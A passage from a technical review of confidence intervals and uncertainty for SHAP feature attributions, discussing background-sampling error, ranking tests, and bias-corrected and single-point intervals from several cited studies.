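These intervals treat the supplied background table as fixed. The product model has only four coalitions, so a program can evaluate them all, and the coalition interval has zero width. But with 100 background points, the estimate can easily be off by 0.17, and a report that shows only the coalition interval omits this error. For some networks, a proof can bound the exact SHAP value, which removes the coalition error without sampling, but the proof also treats the background as fixed.

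### Whether the top feature is really first

Readers often look only at the order of the features. In the product model at (1, 1), the two features have equal SHAP values, and at each background point φ₁(r) − φ₂(r) = r₂ − r₁. This difference has a mean of zero and a variance of 2, so the 95% interval for its mean with 100 points is about ±0.28. In any sample, each feature has a probability of one half of having the larger estimate. A million points would make both estimates very precise, but the order would be just as random.

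To compare two features, an analyst can compute their difference at each background point and apply the usual interval to these differences. Ten features form 45 pairs, however, and correcting for 45 tests leaves each one with little power. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid most of this loss of power by testing only the top of the ranking.

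The procedure compares the highest-scoring feature with each of the others and concludes that it truly ranks first only if every comparison is significant. This needs no correction for the number of comparisons. If another feature truly ranks first, a wrong conclusion requires a significant result against that feature, which happens at most 5% of the time. Because the same data determined which feature to test, each comparison uses the normal distribution conditional on the tested feature having scored highest. The procedure then tests second place and continues down the ranking until a test fails.

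Goldwasser and Hooker also provide a sequential test for analysts who want to keep sampling until the order is significant. Repeating an ordinary test after every batch would produce too many false positives, and the sequential test accounts for the repeated testing.

Goldwasser and Hooker's theory assumes that the estimates for different features are independent. This holds if each feature has its own draws, but not if all features share the same background points. In the product model, sharing gives the two estimates a correlation of −1/3, so assuming independence would understate the standard error of their difference by 13%. They report that their procedures remained valid and were somewhat conservative in experiments.

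### An early test on intensive-care data

The documentation for SHAP's DeepExplainer, a fast approximation for neural networks, recommends a random background sample of 100 observations for a good estimate, or 1,000 for a very good one. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, tested these sizes on a network that predicts death in intensive care. They trained it on 31,442 admissions and explained its predictions for another 13,476. For each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 background samples from the training data and repeated the analysis with each.

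In theory, ten times as many points should reduce the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of ten. The reported variance, summed over all 21 variables, fell by a factor of about 13. For individual variables, the factor ranged from 5 for heart rate to 23 for sodium.

Some of the reported variances are surprisingly large. If the model's output is a probability, an exact SHAP value computed with one background point has a variance of at most 1, and an average over 100 points has a variance of at most 0.01. Summed over 13,476 patients, the variance is at most 135. Yuan and colleagues report a total of 325 for platelet count, and four other variables also exceed the limit. Either DeepExplainer's approximation adds instability or the values are not on the probability scale. An interval for background sampling would not account for any systematic error in the approximation.

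Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their SHAP values' total absolute size over all patients, and divided each ranking into quarters. They then measured how far the same quarter of two rankings contained the same variables, using the Jaccard index, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common:

| Background points | Top quarter | Second | Third | Bottom quarter |
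|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The middle ranks were the least stable at both sizes. A stricter score, which compares the order of neighbouring variables, showed the same pattern. It averaged 0.64 with 1,000 points, where 1 means an identical order. These rankings combine the explanations of thousands of patients, but that does not average out the background error because all patients in a run share the same background sample. The study covers one dataset and one network, so its figures may not apply elsewhere.

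### Disagreement between repeated runs

Hwang and colleagues tested four datasets and five types of model, from decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They explained each test case five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background points, and compared all ten pairs of runs. For the FT-Transformer, the set of top three features differed in 24% of comparisons on a census income dataset, 28% on German Credit, 30% on a diabetes dataset and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

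The SHAP values themselves changed little. Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between two explanations as the square root of the summed squared differences, and almost no pair exceeded their benchmark. But that benchmark is lenient: for ten features it is about 0.125, while on Give Me Some Credit the average distance between an explanation from a sampled background and one from the full training background was only 0.006 to 0.010. Even errors this small can reorder features whose SHAP values are nearly equal. Two features exactly tied for first would swap places in half of all comparisons, not far above the 42.9% observed for the leading feature on this dataset.

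More background data reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background sample from 100 to 1,600 points should cut the standard error to a quarter. The share of comparisons with different top-three sets fell from 49% to 19% with this increase. With 100 points, kernel thinning lowered the disagreement about the leading feature to 32.0%.

Using the full training table as the background shows how much disagreement comes from sampling coalitions. On the diabetes dataset, whose eight features have only 256 coalitions, every run then evaluated all the coalitions on the full background, and the disagreement vanished. On German Credit, where the program only sampled coalitions, the neural networks' top-three sets still differed in roughly 9–13% of comparisons. Hwang and colleagues caution that their random seed did not control the sampling of coalitions,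 so their other German Credit results mix error from sampling the background with error from sampling coalitions.

In another test, on heart arrhythmia data with 278 features, the top three features differed in 78–84% of comparisons. In this test the software kept only ten features per explanation, and different runs often kept different ones. The intervals described above do not account for variation from this selection step.

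### Confident predictions with inconsistent explanations

Hwang and colleagues also compared confident predictions (probability at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (0.4 to 0.6). Explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more. But rankings for confident predictions were also unstable, and for several types of model on Give Me Some Credit they varied more than rankings for uncertain predictions.

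The averaging argument helps to explain why a confident prediction can still have unreliable SHAP values. The output f(x) is the same at every background point, so it adds nothing to the variance of the single-point values. That variance comes from the network's outputs for mixtures of x and the background, which can vary widely even when f(x) is close to 0 or 1. A confident prediction can also be close to the average prediction, in which case its SHAP values have a small total. Only 6.7% of borrowers in Give Me Some Credit defaulted, so for a confident predicted risk of 2%, the ten SHAP values add up to a difference of only a few percentage points, and small errors can easily change their order.

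On German Credit, the network put Alice's probability of being a bad risk at 0.94, far above the average, so her rejection was not of this kind. Her top three features changed between runs because no feature dominated. Six features appeared in the top three at least once in five runs, and none had a median SHAP value above 0.055. The value for her credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank from first to sixth. No two runs had the same set of top three features. For a typical applicant in the same dataset, by contrast, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

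Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs instead of a single explanation. A lender could also average the runs. Five independent samples of 100 background points contain as much information as one sample of 500, so averaging five runs would reduce the standard error by more than half. If the intervals for the differences between Alice's leading features still included zero, the lender should tell her that their order is undetermined.

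## Intervals for average SHAP when the true regression is unknown

The intervals for a fixed network leave out the error from training it. This omission doesn't matter if the question is about the network itself. But a researcher who wants to know how blood pressure affects predicted survival in a population needs population SHAP, the SHAP values of the true regression function, which the network only estimates. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) call the first use of explanations model auditing and the second scientific inquiry. They observe that researchers in fields such as genomics and economics already use explanations for scientific inquiry, usually by explaining a single well-fitting model.

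### Refits that agree on a wrong answer

Refitting a model many times and looking at the spread of the explanations can fail to measure training error, as an example from Marx and colleagues shows. Three features are normally distributed, the first two are highly correlated, and the outcome is the first feature plus noise. They drew 100 subsamples from one dataset, fitted a linear model to each, and computed every feature's mean absolute SHAP. The models agreed with one another, but they consistently understated the importance of the first feature.

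Correlation makes a large error likely. With a correlation of 0.99, 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, the first feature's coefficient has a standard error of about 0.7. A fit to one dataset can easily split the true weight of 1 equally between the two features. Refits on subsamples then vary around that fit's estimate rather than the true weight. If each subsample contains 90% of the rows, the refits vary only about a third as much as estimates from new datasets would.

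### Three uncertainty sets

Marx and colleagues propose three kinds of uncertainty set for the true model's explanation. The frequentist set needs no prior beliefs about the model. Suppose that, with 95% probability, the training loss and the expected loss differ by at most ε for every model in a class at once. The true model has the lowest expected loss, so its training loss is at most 2ε above the lowest training loss in the class. The analyst keeps every model within that margin and reports the smallest and largest values of a feature's importance among them. If the class contains the true model, this interval has at least 95% coverage at the actual sample size.

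But the margin can be very wide. One of the two terms in the formula for ε is already 0.37 with 100 observations, so the set includes models whose mean squared error is 0.73 above the best. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, changing the first two weights from 1 and 0 to −5 and 6 raises the expected squared error by only 0.72. For a neural network, finding the smallest and largest importance is also a hard optimization problem. An imperfect search stops short of the extremes, which makes the interval too narrow and invalidates the guarantee.

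The Bayesian set starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible true models. The analyst draws models from the posterior, the prior updated with the data, and takes the middle 95% of their explanations as the interval. If the prior is right and the draws are exact, the interval contains the true explanation with at least 95% probability given this dataset.

Exact posterior draws require too much computation for most neural networks, so the conformal set uses only the prior. The analyst draws a model from the prior, uses it to generate new outcomes for the real inputs, trains a second model on those outcomes in the usual way, and records the distance between the two models' explanations. After 100 repetitions, the 96th smallest distance becomes the margin around the explanation from the real data. The 95% guarantee is weaker here because it holds on average over models drawn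 from the prior, not for the particular dataset.

Marx and colleagues compared the methods on linear models with a correlation of 0.99 between two of the three features. They drew 100 sets of true weights and simulated 100 observations for each:

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive refits | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |
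| Bayesian, prior with the wrong mean | 75% | 0.86 |
| Conformal, prior with the wrong mean | 99% | 1.06 |

In the last two rows, the true weights averaged 1 but the prior put their average at 0. The conformal set happened to become more cautious, although nothing guarantees this for other wrong priors. (The paper's formula makes a linear model's SHAP values add up to the prediction, instead of the prediction minus its average. This matters little here because every feature has mean zero.)

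Marx and colleagues also applied the conformal method to small neural networks on eight real datasets. In the fuel-economy data, a car's engine displacement, horsepower and weight were clearly important. In a protein dataset, the intervals left too much uncertainty to rank the features. The prior for these networks drew every weight from a normal distribution, so the guarantee covers relationships that such random networks would produce. Real relationships may differ, and they acknowledge that a meaningful prior for a neural network is hard to choose.

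### The bias from plugging in a fitted model

Whitehouse and colleagues derive large-sample intervals for the mean squared and mean absolute SHAP of the true regression function, using neither a prior nor a class that must contain the true model. They write that no interval methods for these two averages existed before, though the sets from Marx and colleagues do cover mean absolute SHAP under stronger assumptions.

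The simplest way to estimate mean squared SHAP is to train a model, compute its SHAP value for each observation and average the squares. Suppose Y = X + noise, where X is standard normal. The true SHAP value at x is x, so the true mean squared SHAP is 1. Flexible learners often smooth their predictions, so the trained model might predict 0.9x instead of x. Its mean squared SHAP is then 0.81, and with 10,000 observations the usual 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.79 to 0.83. This interval excludes the true value of 1, and averaging over more observations would only narrow it around 0.81.

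Let Δ(x) be the error in the estimated SHAP value at x. The bias in the average is then

E[(φ + Δ)²] − E[φ²] = 2E[φΔ] + E[Δ²].

In the example, the first term is −0.20 and the second is 0.01. The first term is the first-order bias, which is proportional to the error itself. It disappears relative to ordinary sampling error only if the model's error shrinks faster than 1/√n, and Whitehouse and colleagues note that this is generally impossible even for simple parametric models. In a correctly specified linear regression, an analyst can at least calculate how the coefficients vary and widen the interval accordingly. The smoothing error of a flexible learner has no such known distribution. (Intervals for predictive importance avoid the problem because predictiveness is flat at its maximum.)

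### Two corrections

Whitehouse and colleagues remove the first-order bias by adding two correction terms to the squared SHAP value. They call φ the SHAP curve, the function that gives a feature's SHAP value at every input. Below, φ and μ stand for the estimated SHAP curve and the estimated regression function. For two independent observations (X, Y) and (X′, Y′), the corrected score is

φ(X)² + 2φ(X)[ψ(X, X′) − φ(X)] + α(X′)[Y′ − μ(X′)].

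The first term is the simple estimate, which averages 0.81 in the example.

The second term corrects the SHAP curve. ψ(X, X′) is the single-point value from the fixed-network case, with μ as the model and X′ as the background point, so its average over X′ is the exact SHAP value of μ. The factor 2φ(X) is the slope of the square, which converts a small error in φ into an error in φ². If μ is correct but φ is 0.9x instead of x, the second term adds an average of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. This raises the total from 0.81 to 0.99, leaving only the squared error of 0.01.

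But μ usually has errors too. If μ(x) is also 0.9x, ψ equals φ on average and the second term adds nothing. The third term uses the observed outcomes to correct μ's error. The residual Y′ − μ(X′) averages 0.1x′ at a given x′, and the weight α converts the residual into its effect on mean squared SHAP. With one feature, α(X′) is 2φ(X′), so the third term adds an average of 0.18 and the total is again 0.99.

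The corrected interval is wider because it also accounts for the noise in the outcomes. If the noise variance is 1, the half-width with 10,000 observations is about 0.05 instead of 0.02. An interval centred on 0.99 then runs from about 0.94 to 1.04 and contains the true value.

With several features, α is harder to calculate. SHAP evaluates the regression function at mixed inputs, which take some features from one observation and the rest from another. There are no outcomes for these inputs, so the correction has to reuse residuals from real observations. It gives more weight to observations whose combination of features is relatively common among the mixed inputs. For a coalition S, this weight is the ratio

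ω_S(x) = p(x_S) p(x_−S) / p(x),

where p(x) is the density of the real data and x_−S contains the features outside S. In the hiring example, male good lifters make up 50% of the real applicants and 45% of the mixed ones, so their ratio is 0.9. The formula for α combines these ratios, over all 2ᵈ coalitions, with the average of 2φ(X) given the features in each coalition.

The third term would be unnecessary if the target were the mean squared SHAP of the trained network itself. An analyst can run the network on any mixed input, so there is no regression error to correct.

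### Why the score uses pairs

An unbiased estimate of a SHAP value requires two observations, because the second serves as a random background point. Whitehouse and colleagues average the score over all pairs in a sample, using each member of a pair in both roles. This average is a U-statistic.

A sample of 1,000 observations has 499,500 pairs, but each observation appears in 999 of them, so treating the pairs as independent would make the standard error far too small. The theorem shows that in large samples the estimate behaves like an average of n independent contributions, one from each observation. If σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of these contributions, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ̂/√n.

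### Mean absolute SHAP and the kink at zero

SHAP software more often reports mean absolute SHAP, which is harder to correct because the correction uses the slope of the absolute value, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Suppose a case has a true SHAP value of 0.05 and an estimate of −0.05. The absolute value of the estimate is 0.05, which is correct. But the correction multiplies the difference of 0.10 by the wrong slope, −1, and adds the result, so the corrected value is −0.05.

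The problem would disappear if every SHAP value were well away from zero. Whitehouse and colleagues reject this assumption as unrealistic because a feature may be irrelevant for part of the population. Instead, they replace |u| with a smooth function,

|u| tanh(β|u|).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is zero at zero and approaches 1 for large values. With β = 10, the function is 0.500 at u = 0.5, 0.076 at u = 0.1 and 0.001 at u = 0.01. It is exact at zero, so any number of SHAP values can be exactly zero. (The main text's formula for the slope omits a square that a lemma in the appendix includes.)

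Smoothing lowers the estimate slightly because the function is below |u| everywhere except at zero. For a feature whose SHAP values are standard normal, mean absolute SHAP is 0.80, and smoothing with β = 10 reduces it by about 0.003. A larger β reduces this bias but sharpens the bend near zero, which makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in the SHAP curve. After the correction, the remaining error from the curve can be as large as β times the curve's mean squared error.

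The solution is to let β grow with the sample size, but not too fast. If the density of the nonzero SHAP values is bounded near zero, β must grow faster than n^(1/4) for the smoothing bias to become negligible. The SHAP curve's error must then shrink faster than n^(−3/8), compared with n^(−1/4) for mean squared SHAP. With 10,000 observations, n^(−3/8) is about 0.03 and n^(−1/4) is 0.1. If small SHAP values are more common, β must grow faster and the error must shrink faster too. The theorem gives only the growth rate, so the analyst still has to choose β for a given sample.

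### Outcomes and overlap

Both theorems require independent observations with bounded outcomes. A yes-or-no outcome is bounded, but incomes and prices have no natural limit. Whitehouse and colleagues say that weaker conditions on the outcome's moments would typically be enough, but would make the proof more complicated.

The overlap condition is more restrictive. Every mixed input must be possible in the real data, and the ratios ω_S must not be extreme too often. The hiring pool violates the first requirement because 5% of the mixed applicants are good lifters who are not male, but no real applicant is. Data with both a minimum and a maximum for the same measurement, like the intensive-care records in Williamson and Feng's study, also violate it, because mixing two patients can produce a minimum heart rate above the maximum.

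If some combinations of features never occur, the true regression function is undefined for them. Population SHAP is then undefined too, and no correction can fix this. A trained network's SHAP values can still be computed, because the network produces outputs even for impossible inputs.

The second part requires the ratios to have a finite moment of some order above 2. Strong correlation can violate this even if every combination is possible. For two jointly normal features, the requirement holds only if their correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5. It therefore fails in the simulations of Marx and colleagues (correlation 0.99) and in the earlier example of an ignored feature (correlation 0.8). Marx and colleagues do not need overlap for their frequentist set because they assume that the model class remains correct for combinations that are rare in the data.

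With more than two jointly normal features, even modest correlations can together violate the condition. It fails once the other features together explain a quarter of the variance of any one feature in a linear regression. Many real datasets contain features that are this easy to predict from the others, although Whitehouse and colleagues describe the requirement on the ratios as mild.

Conditional SHAP avoids mixed inputs, but Whitehouse and colleagues leave intervals for its averages to future work. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) proves a large-sample theorem for a conditional Shapley importance averaged over the population. The theorem uses cross-fitting and requires the error in every coalition's estimated value to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). But conditional attributions can credit a feature that the regression function does not depend on,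 so this importance does not measure how much the function depends on each feature.

### How fast the models must learn

The analyst has to estimate four functions: the SHAP curve, the regression function, the slope that multiplies the second term, and the weight α. These estimates must come from data not used in the final average. Because the corrections remove first-order errors, only squares of errors and products of two errors remain, and each of these must shrink faster than 1/√n. A poor estimate of α can therefore be acceptable if the regression estimate is very good.

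This condition is hard to verify for neural networks. The regression estimate has to be accurate at mixed inputs as well as real ones, and when features are correlated, many mixed inputs have few training cases nearby. If the ratios ω_S have an upper limit, ordinary accuracy on real data is enough. Correlated normal features have no such limit, so the theorem then requires a stricter measure of accuracy that penalizes large errors more heavily.

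The smoothness requirement also grows with the number of features, d. The n^(−3/8) rate for mean absolute SHAP raises the requirement from more than d/2 derivatives to more than 3d/2, which is more than 55 for the 37 features in the intensive-care study. An additive function would need far fewer derivatives, but an analyst often cannot know whether the true function is additive.

Whitehouse and colleagues also propose a way to learn the SHAP curve. They train a model to predict ψ(X, X′) from X, and add a correction to the training loss because errors in the estimated regression carry over into the targets. The correction is again based on reweighted residuals. They prove that, with this correction, errors in the regression and the weights have only a second-order effect on the learned curve.

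Their examples of suitable function classes include parametric models and kernel methods, but they give no learning rate for neural networks. The proof also assumes that training finds the function with the lowest loss in its class, which standard neural network training does not guarantee. It requires the ratios ω_S to stay between two positive limits, and correlated normal features violate this however weak the correlation.

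### A floor for irrelevant features

If a feature has no effect on the regression function, its SHAP value is zero everywhere, and the normal approximation fails, as it does for an R-squared share of zero. The standard error and the estimation error both shrink faster than 1/√n, so the ordinary interval can exclude zero too often.

Whitehouse and colleagues propose using the estimated variance or a floor c, whichever is larger. For an irrelevant feature, the interval's width then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n while the error shrinks faster, so coverage approaches 100%. For features with a variance above c, the interval is unchanged in large samples.

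The printed formula takes the smaller of the estimated variance and c, but the text requires the larger. Taking the smaller would leave the interval for an irrelevant feature as narrow as before and make the intervals for important features too narrow.

The floor limits how small an effect the interval can detect. With c = 1 and 10,000 observations, the half-width is at least 0.02, so the interval cannot distinguish a mean squared SHAP of 0.01 from zero. A smaller c lowers the floor, but coverage for an irrelevant feature is then reliable only in larger samples. The estimate can also be negative, because the corrections can subtract more than the squared SHAP values add. Whitehouse and colleagues leave to future work a general test of whether a feature is relevant.

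### What the experiments measure

The experiments in the paper's appendix measure only how accurately neural networks learn the SHAP curve of one feature. They do not estimate mean squared or mean absolute SHAP, and they do not test the coverage of the intervals, so they give no evidence about how large a sample must be for a "95%" interval to have close to 95% coverage.

The simulated data have five correlated normal features and an outcome that depends on them through sines, cosines, products and other nonlinear terms. Networks with three hidden layers estimate both the regression function and the SHAP curve. Whitehouse and colleagues compare their corrected learner with the simple one. They also compare splitting the data between the two networks with using all of it for both. They use nine sample sizes and six random seeds, and measure the error at 200 inputs against a close approximation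 of the true SHAP values.

They report that the correction consistently improved accuracy, and that using all the data for both networks helped most in small samples:

| Learner | Mean squared error, n = 500 | Mean squared error, n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, all data for both networks | 0.681 | 0.141 |
| Simple, data split between networks | 1.745 | 0.288 |

The two rows differ in both the correction and the use of data, so the gap between them does not measure the benefit of the correction alone. The better learner also violates the theory's requirement that the two networks use separate data. The ratios ω_S are easier to estimate in this experiment than they would be in practice, because the corrected learner assumes normally distributed features and the simulated features are normal.

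These figures also give a rough check of the learning rate. When the sample grew by a factor of 40, the corrected learner's mean squared error fell by a factor of 4.8. It would have fallen by a factor of 6.3 if the root mean squared error shrank at n^(−1/4), and by a factor of 16 at n^(−3/8). With only six seeds, the observed factor is compatible with n^(−1/4) but far from what n^(−3/8) would give. Two sample sizes cannot establish a limiting rate, but the networks showed no sign of learning fast enough for the mean absolute SHAP interval, even with five features and 20,000 observations.

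## Intervals for the SHAP value of a single prediction

Most readers of a SHAP plot want to understand one prediction, such as one patient's risk. If they are asking only about a given network, the intervals for a fixed network are enough, because they can run it as often as they like. A doctor who wants to know how a blood pressure reading affects the expected outcome of similar patients needs population SHAP at a single input. Williamson and Feng doubted in 2020 that valid inference was possible for a single observation. Later work has found two partial solutions. One gives intervals that narrow very slowly when there are many features, and the other replaces the SHAP value with a smoothed version.

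### Why averages are easier than single points

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 observations of one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise in the outcome has variance 1. All 10,000 observations help to estimate the average outcome, so noise contributes a standard error of only 0.01. To estimate the expected outcome at 0.5, the analyst has to use nearby observations. The 200 or so between 0.49 and 0.51 give a standard error of 0.07. A wider window would contain more observations, but could add bias because their expected outcomes may differ from the one at 0.5. With two features, a window of the same width in each contains about four observations, and with three it usually contains none.

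This difficulty extends to SHAP values because, by the efficiency axiom, they add up at an input x to the true regression function at x minus its average. If every SHAP value could be estimated with an error of order 1/√n, so could the regression function at x, but no estimator achieves this for smooth functions of unknown form. The argument applies to both marginal and conditional SHAP.

*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* states that the value of a curve at one point is not pathwise differentiable. A slight change in the data distribution, confined to a tiny region around x, can change the curve's value at x substantially and still be hard to detect in a sample. The bias corrections for average SHAP require pathwise differentiability, so they cannot be used for the SHAP value at a single point.

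By contrast, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* computes a conditional Shapley estimate for each observation and averages the results. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of these estimates divided by √n. With a standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 observations, the standard error is 0.01, but the error in any single observation's estimate may be far larger.

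The obstacle disappears if the analyst knows the form of the regression function, as in the affine case, or if the features have only a few possible values. For example, half of the applicants in the hiring pool are male good lifters, so the expected outcome for this group is an average over many people.

### Shapley curves

Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle (2022), in *Shapley Curves*, derive intervals at a single point for continuous features, without assuming a form for the regression function. A Shapley curve is the conditional version of the SHAP curve for the true regression function, so the value of a coalition S is the expected outcome given the features in S. With two features, the first one's curve is

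φ₁(x) = ½[m₁(x₁) − E(Y)] + ½[m(x₁, x₂) − m₂(x₂)],

where m is the regression on both features, and m₁ and m₂ are the regressions on one. As with other conditional attributions, the curve can be nonzero for a feature that the regression function ignores.

Miftachov and colleagues study two estimators. The component-based estimator fits a separate regression for every coalition, 2ᵈ in total, and inserts the results into the Shapley formula. Each regression is local linear, fitting a straight line or plane to the observations near x, with more weight on closer ones. A bandwidth sets the size of this neighborhood. The integration-based estimator fits only the regression on all features, then averages its predictions over the conditional distribution of the absent features.

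The two estimators have the same large-sample variance, but the integration-based one generally has more bias. A bandwidth that suits the regression on all features is too wide for smaller coalitions, which have more observations near each point. Miftachov and colleagues expect the same problem with neural networks and random forests, because analysts tune them for the full set of features.

The simulated data had three features and 300 to 2,000 observations. For the two features with curved effects, the component-based estimator had a smaller error than the integration-based estimator in 29 of 32 comparisons. The third feature had a straight-line effect, for which a wide bandwidth works well, and the integration-based estimator had the smaller error in all 16 comparisons.

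### How the required sample grows with the number of features

The theory requires the regression function and the density of the features to have two continuous derivatives. The density must stay above a positive constant, and x must not lie on the edge of the data's range. Under these conditions, the typical error of an estimated Shapley curve shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(4+d)) for d features. No estimator can achieve a faster rate for every function with two derivatives.

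The regression on all d features converges most slowly, so its error dominates in large samples. The Shapley formula gives this regression a weight of 1/d, so the error in every feature's Shapley value is approximately 1/d times the regression's error at x. The variance of this error is proportional to the noise variance and inversely proportional to the density at x. Unusual inputs, which are often the ones people most want explained, therefore have the widest intervals.

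The features share this error, so it cancels in the difference between two of their Shapley values. With two features, φ₁(x) − φ₂(x) = m₁(x₁) − m₂(x₂), which requires only regressions on a single feature. But with d features, the difference depends on regressions on d − 1 features, so when d is large, ranking the features is almost as hard as estimating their Shapley values.

For a rough calculation, suppose the error is exactly n^(−2/(4+d)). An error of 0.1 then requires 10^((4+d)/2) observations, and halving the error multiplies the sample by 2^((4+d)/2). The first row of the table uses 1/√n, the error of a population average:

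| Target | Observations for an error of 0.1 | Growth in sample to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | 100 | 4 times |
| Single point, 1 feature | 316 | 5.7 times |
| Single point, 2 features | 1,000 | 8 times |
| Single point, 5 features | 32,000 | 23 times |
| Single point, 10 features | 10 million | 128 times |
| Single point, 20 features | 1 trillion | 4,096 times |

The actual numbers also depend on the noise, the density and the curvature, but the growth factors do not.

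A simpler regression function is easier to estimate. If it is additive and the features are independent, each Shapley curve depends on only one feature and can be estimated at the one-feature rate, regardless of the number of features. Deep networks can also converge faster when the function is built from components that each depend on only a few variables. Miftachov and colleagues note that this faster rate carries over to Shapley curves if the features are independent. But the corresponding normal approximation is still an open problem, so it can't yet be used to build confidence intervals from these network estimates.

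### A bootstrap interval and its coverage

With the bandwidth that minimises the total error, the bias is about as large as the standard error and does not become negligible in larger samples. An interval therefore has to correct for it. Miftachov and colleagues use a wild bootstrap, which keeps the features fixed and generates new outcomes:

1. Fit the regression for every coalition and record the residuals.
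2. Fit a second, smoother version of each regression with a wider bandwidth. These smoother fits play the role of the truth.
3. Multiply each observation's residuals by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and add them to the smoother fits. This gives a new set of outcomes for each coalition.
4. Refit the regressions to the new outcomes with the original bandwidths, and record how far the resulting Shapley value is from that of the smoother fits.

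After many repetitions of steps 3 and 4, the middle 95% of the recorded differences estimates the range of the error. The printed formula adds the limits of this range to the original estimate, but the theorem implies that the analyst should subtract them. If the estimate is 0.1 too high on average and the bootstrap differences correctly centre on 0.1, subtracting the limits removes the bias, while adding them doubles it to 0.2.

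Miftachov and colleagues tested the interval on a function of two features made up of sines, cosines and a small linear term. The 95% intervals had the following coverage in 1,000 simulated datasets per setting:

| Observations | Feature 1, normal noise | Feature 2, normal noise | Feature 1, heavy-tailed noise | Feature 2, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 85% | 92% | 86% |
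| 500 | 93% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| 4,000 | 95% | 93% | 94% | 95% |

They attribute the shortfall to the bias of local linear regression. If the simulations followed the printed formula, the doubled bias may also have contributed. The good coverage at 4,000 observations was achieved with only two features. By the rough calculation above, an analyst with ten features would need about 250 million observations for an equally small error.

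The application uses 38,435 US vehicle prices from 2001 to 2020 and only three of the 20 available features: horsepower, weight and length. For a vehicle of typical weight and length, horsepower contributed less to the price in later years. The intervals were wider for unusually light and heavy vehicles. Above 5,500 pounds, for example, the data include both cargo vans and luxury SUVs, whose prices differ widely.

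Each interval is for one input, so drawing intervals along a whole curve requires a correction for multiple comparisons, as does reporting many features. The intervals in the application also warrant caution because Miftachov and colleagues chose the bandwidths partly to make the curves smooth and easy to interpret.

### Inference on a smoothed curve

*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* avoids the slow rate by changing the estimand. It mainly studies how features explain differences in a treatment's effect, so it defines the value of a coalition as the average effect among people with the given feature values. The same method works for predictions if the average outcome replaces the average effect, which gives the Shapley curves described above.

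Let γ(x) be a Shapley curve. The smoothed curve at x is a weighted average of γ over the whole population:

γ_K(x) = E[K(x, X′) γ(X′)].

The kernel K(x, X′) measures how similar a random person's features X′ are to x. A common choice is exp(−‖x − X′‖²/(2h²)), where h is the bandwidth. The paper recommends setting h from the median distance between observations, so the neighbourhood does not shrink as the sample grows. Each point on the smoothed curve is therefore a population average, and the error in estimating it can shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

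The estimator needs a bias correction similar to the one for average SHAP, and the theorem again holds only if the errors of the fitted models are within a limit. Under the paper's smoothness conditions for kernel regression, meeting that limit requires roughly d/2 derivatives for d features, so having many features remains a problem.

The bootstrap then gives a confidence set for the entire smoothed curve and a band of constant width that, in large samples, contains the whole curve with at least 95% probability. A feature passes the test for importance if the confidence set excludes the zero curve. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian one on a bounded range, the smoothed curve is zero only if the original is zero for essentially everyone, so the test is also valid for the original curve. The test avoids the boundary problem of R-squared shares because a Shapley curve can be positive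 or negative.

### What smoothing hides

With such a kernel, two different curves never have the same smoothed version, so in principle no information is lost. But the band cannot be read as a range for the SHAP value at x. Take a single standard normal feature with the Shapley curve γ(x) = x, and set h = 1. The smoothed curve is 0.28 at x = 1 and 0.11 at x = 3, although the SHAP value is three times as large at x = 3. The smoothed curve is lower there because few people have feature values near 3 and the formula does not adjust for this.

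Recovering the original curve from the smoothed one would also magnify small errors. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a wide range and the Shapley curve is a wave. If the wave repeats every four bandwidths, smoothing leaves it with 29% of the height that a nearly flat curve would keep, and with only 0.7% if it repeats every two. On a scale where a flat curve keeps its full height, a band of ±0.01 around zero would then be compatible with a wave of height 1.4 that repeats every two bandwidths.

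An analyst can restrict the test to a region, for example to ask whether a feature matters among applicants similar to Alice. This is closer to a question about one prediction, but a smaller region contains fewer observations, and the result still describes the group, not Alice alone.

### Simulations and a vaccine trial

The paper's simulations evaluate the test but not the coverage of the band. The main experiments have five or ten features and 250 to 2,000 observations. The test kept false positives near the intended rate. It often missed real effects in small samples but missed fewer as the sample grew. Approximating the Shapley values with 40 random feature orders made little difference, although the paper recommends using more orders than observations.

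The experiments also compare the method with an existing test, using a leave-one-out measure instead of Shapley values. The existing test was worse at detecting a smooth effect but better at detecting a rapidly oscillating one, as one would expect if smoothing hides such effects. It also produced too many false positives, so its advantage on the oscillating effect is hard to interpret.

The data example uses 597 people from a COVID-19 vaccine trial who had evidence of earlier infection, 305 of whom received the vaccine. The outcome is the level of neutralizing antibodies against the Omicron BA.1 strain on day 43. For the Shapley measure, only country (adjusted p = 0.017) and the initial level of these antibodies (adjusted p = 0.0498) were significant among the six features after correction for multiple testing. Age had the largest estimated importance, 0.050 compared with 0.034 for country,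 but its unadjusted p-value was 0.32.

People with lower initial antibody levels tended to gain more from the vaccine. The test supports the conclusion that the initial level matters for at least some people, but it does not give a doctor an interval for how much that level contributed to a particular patient's predicted benefit.

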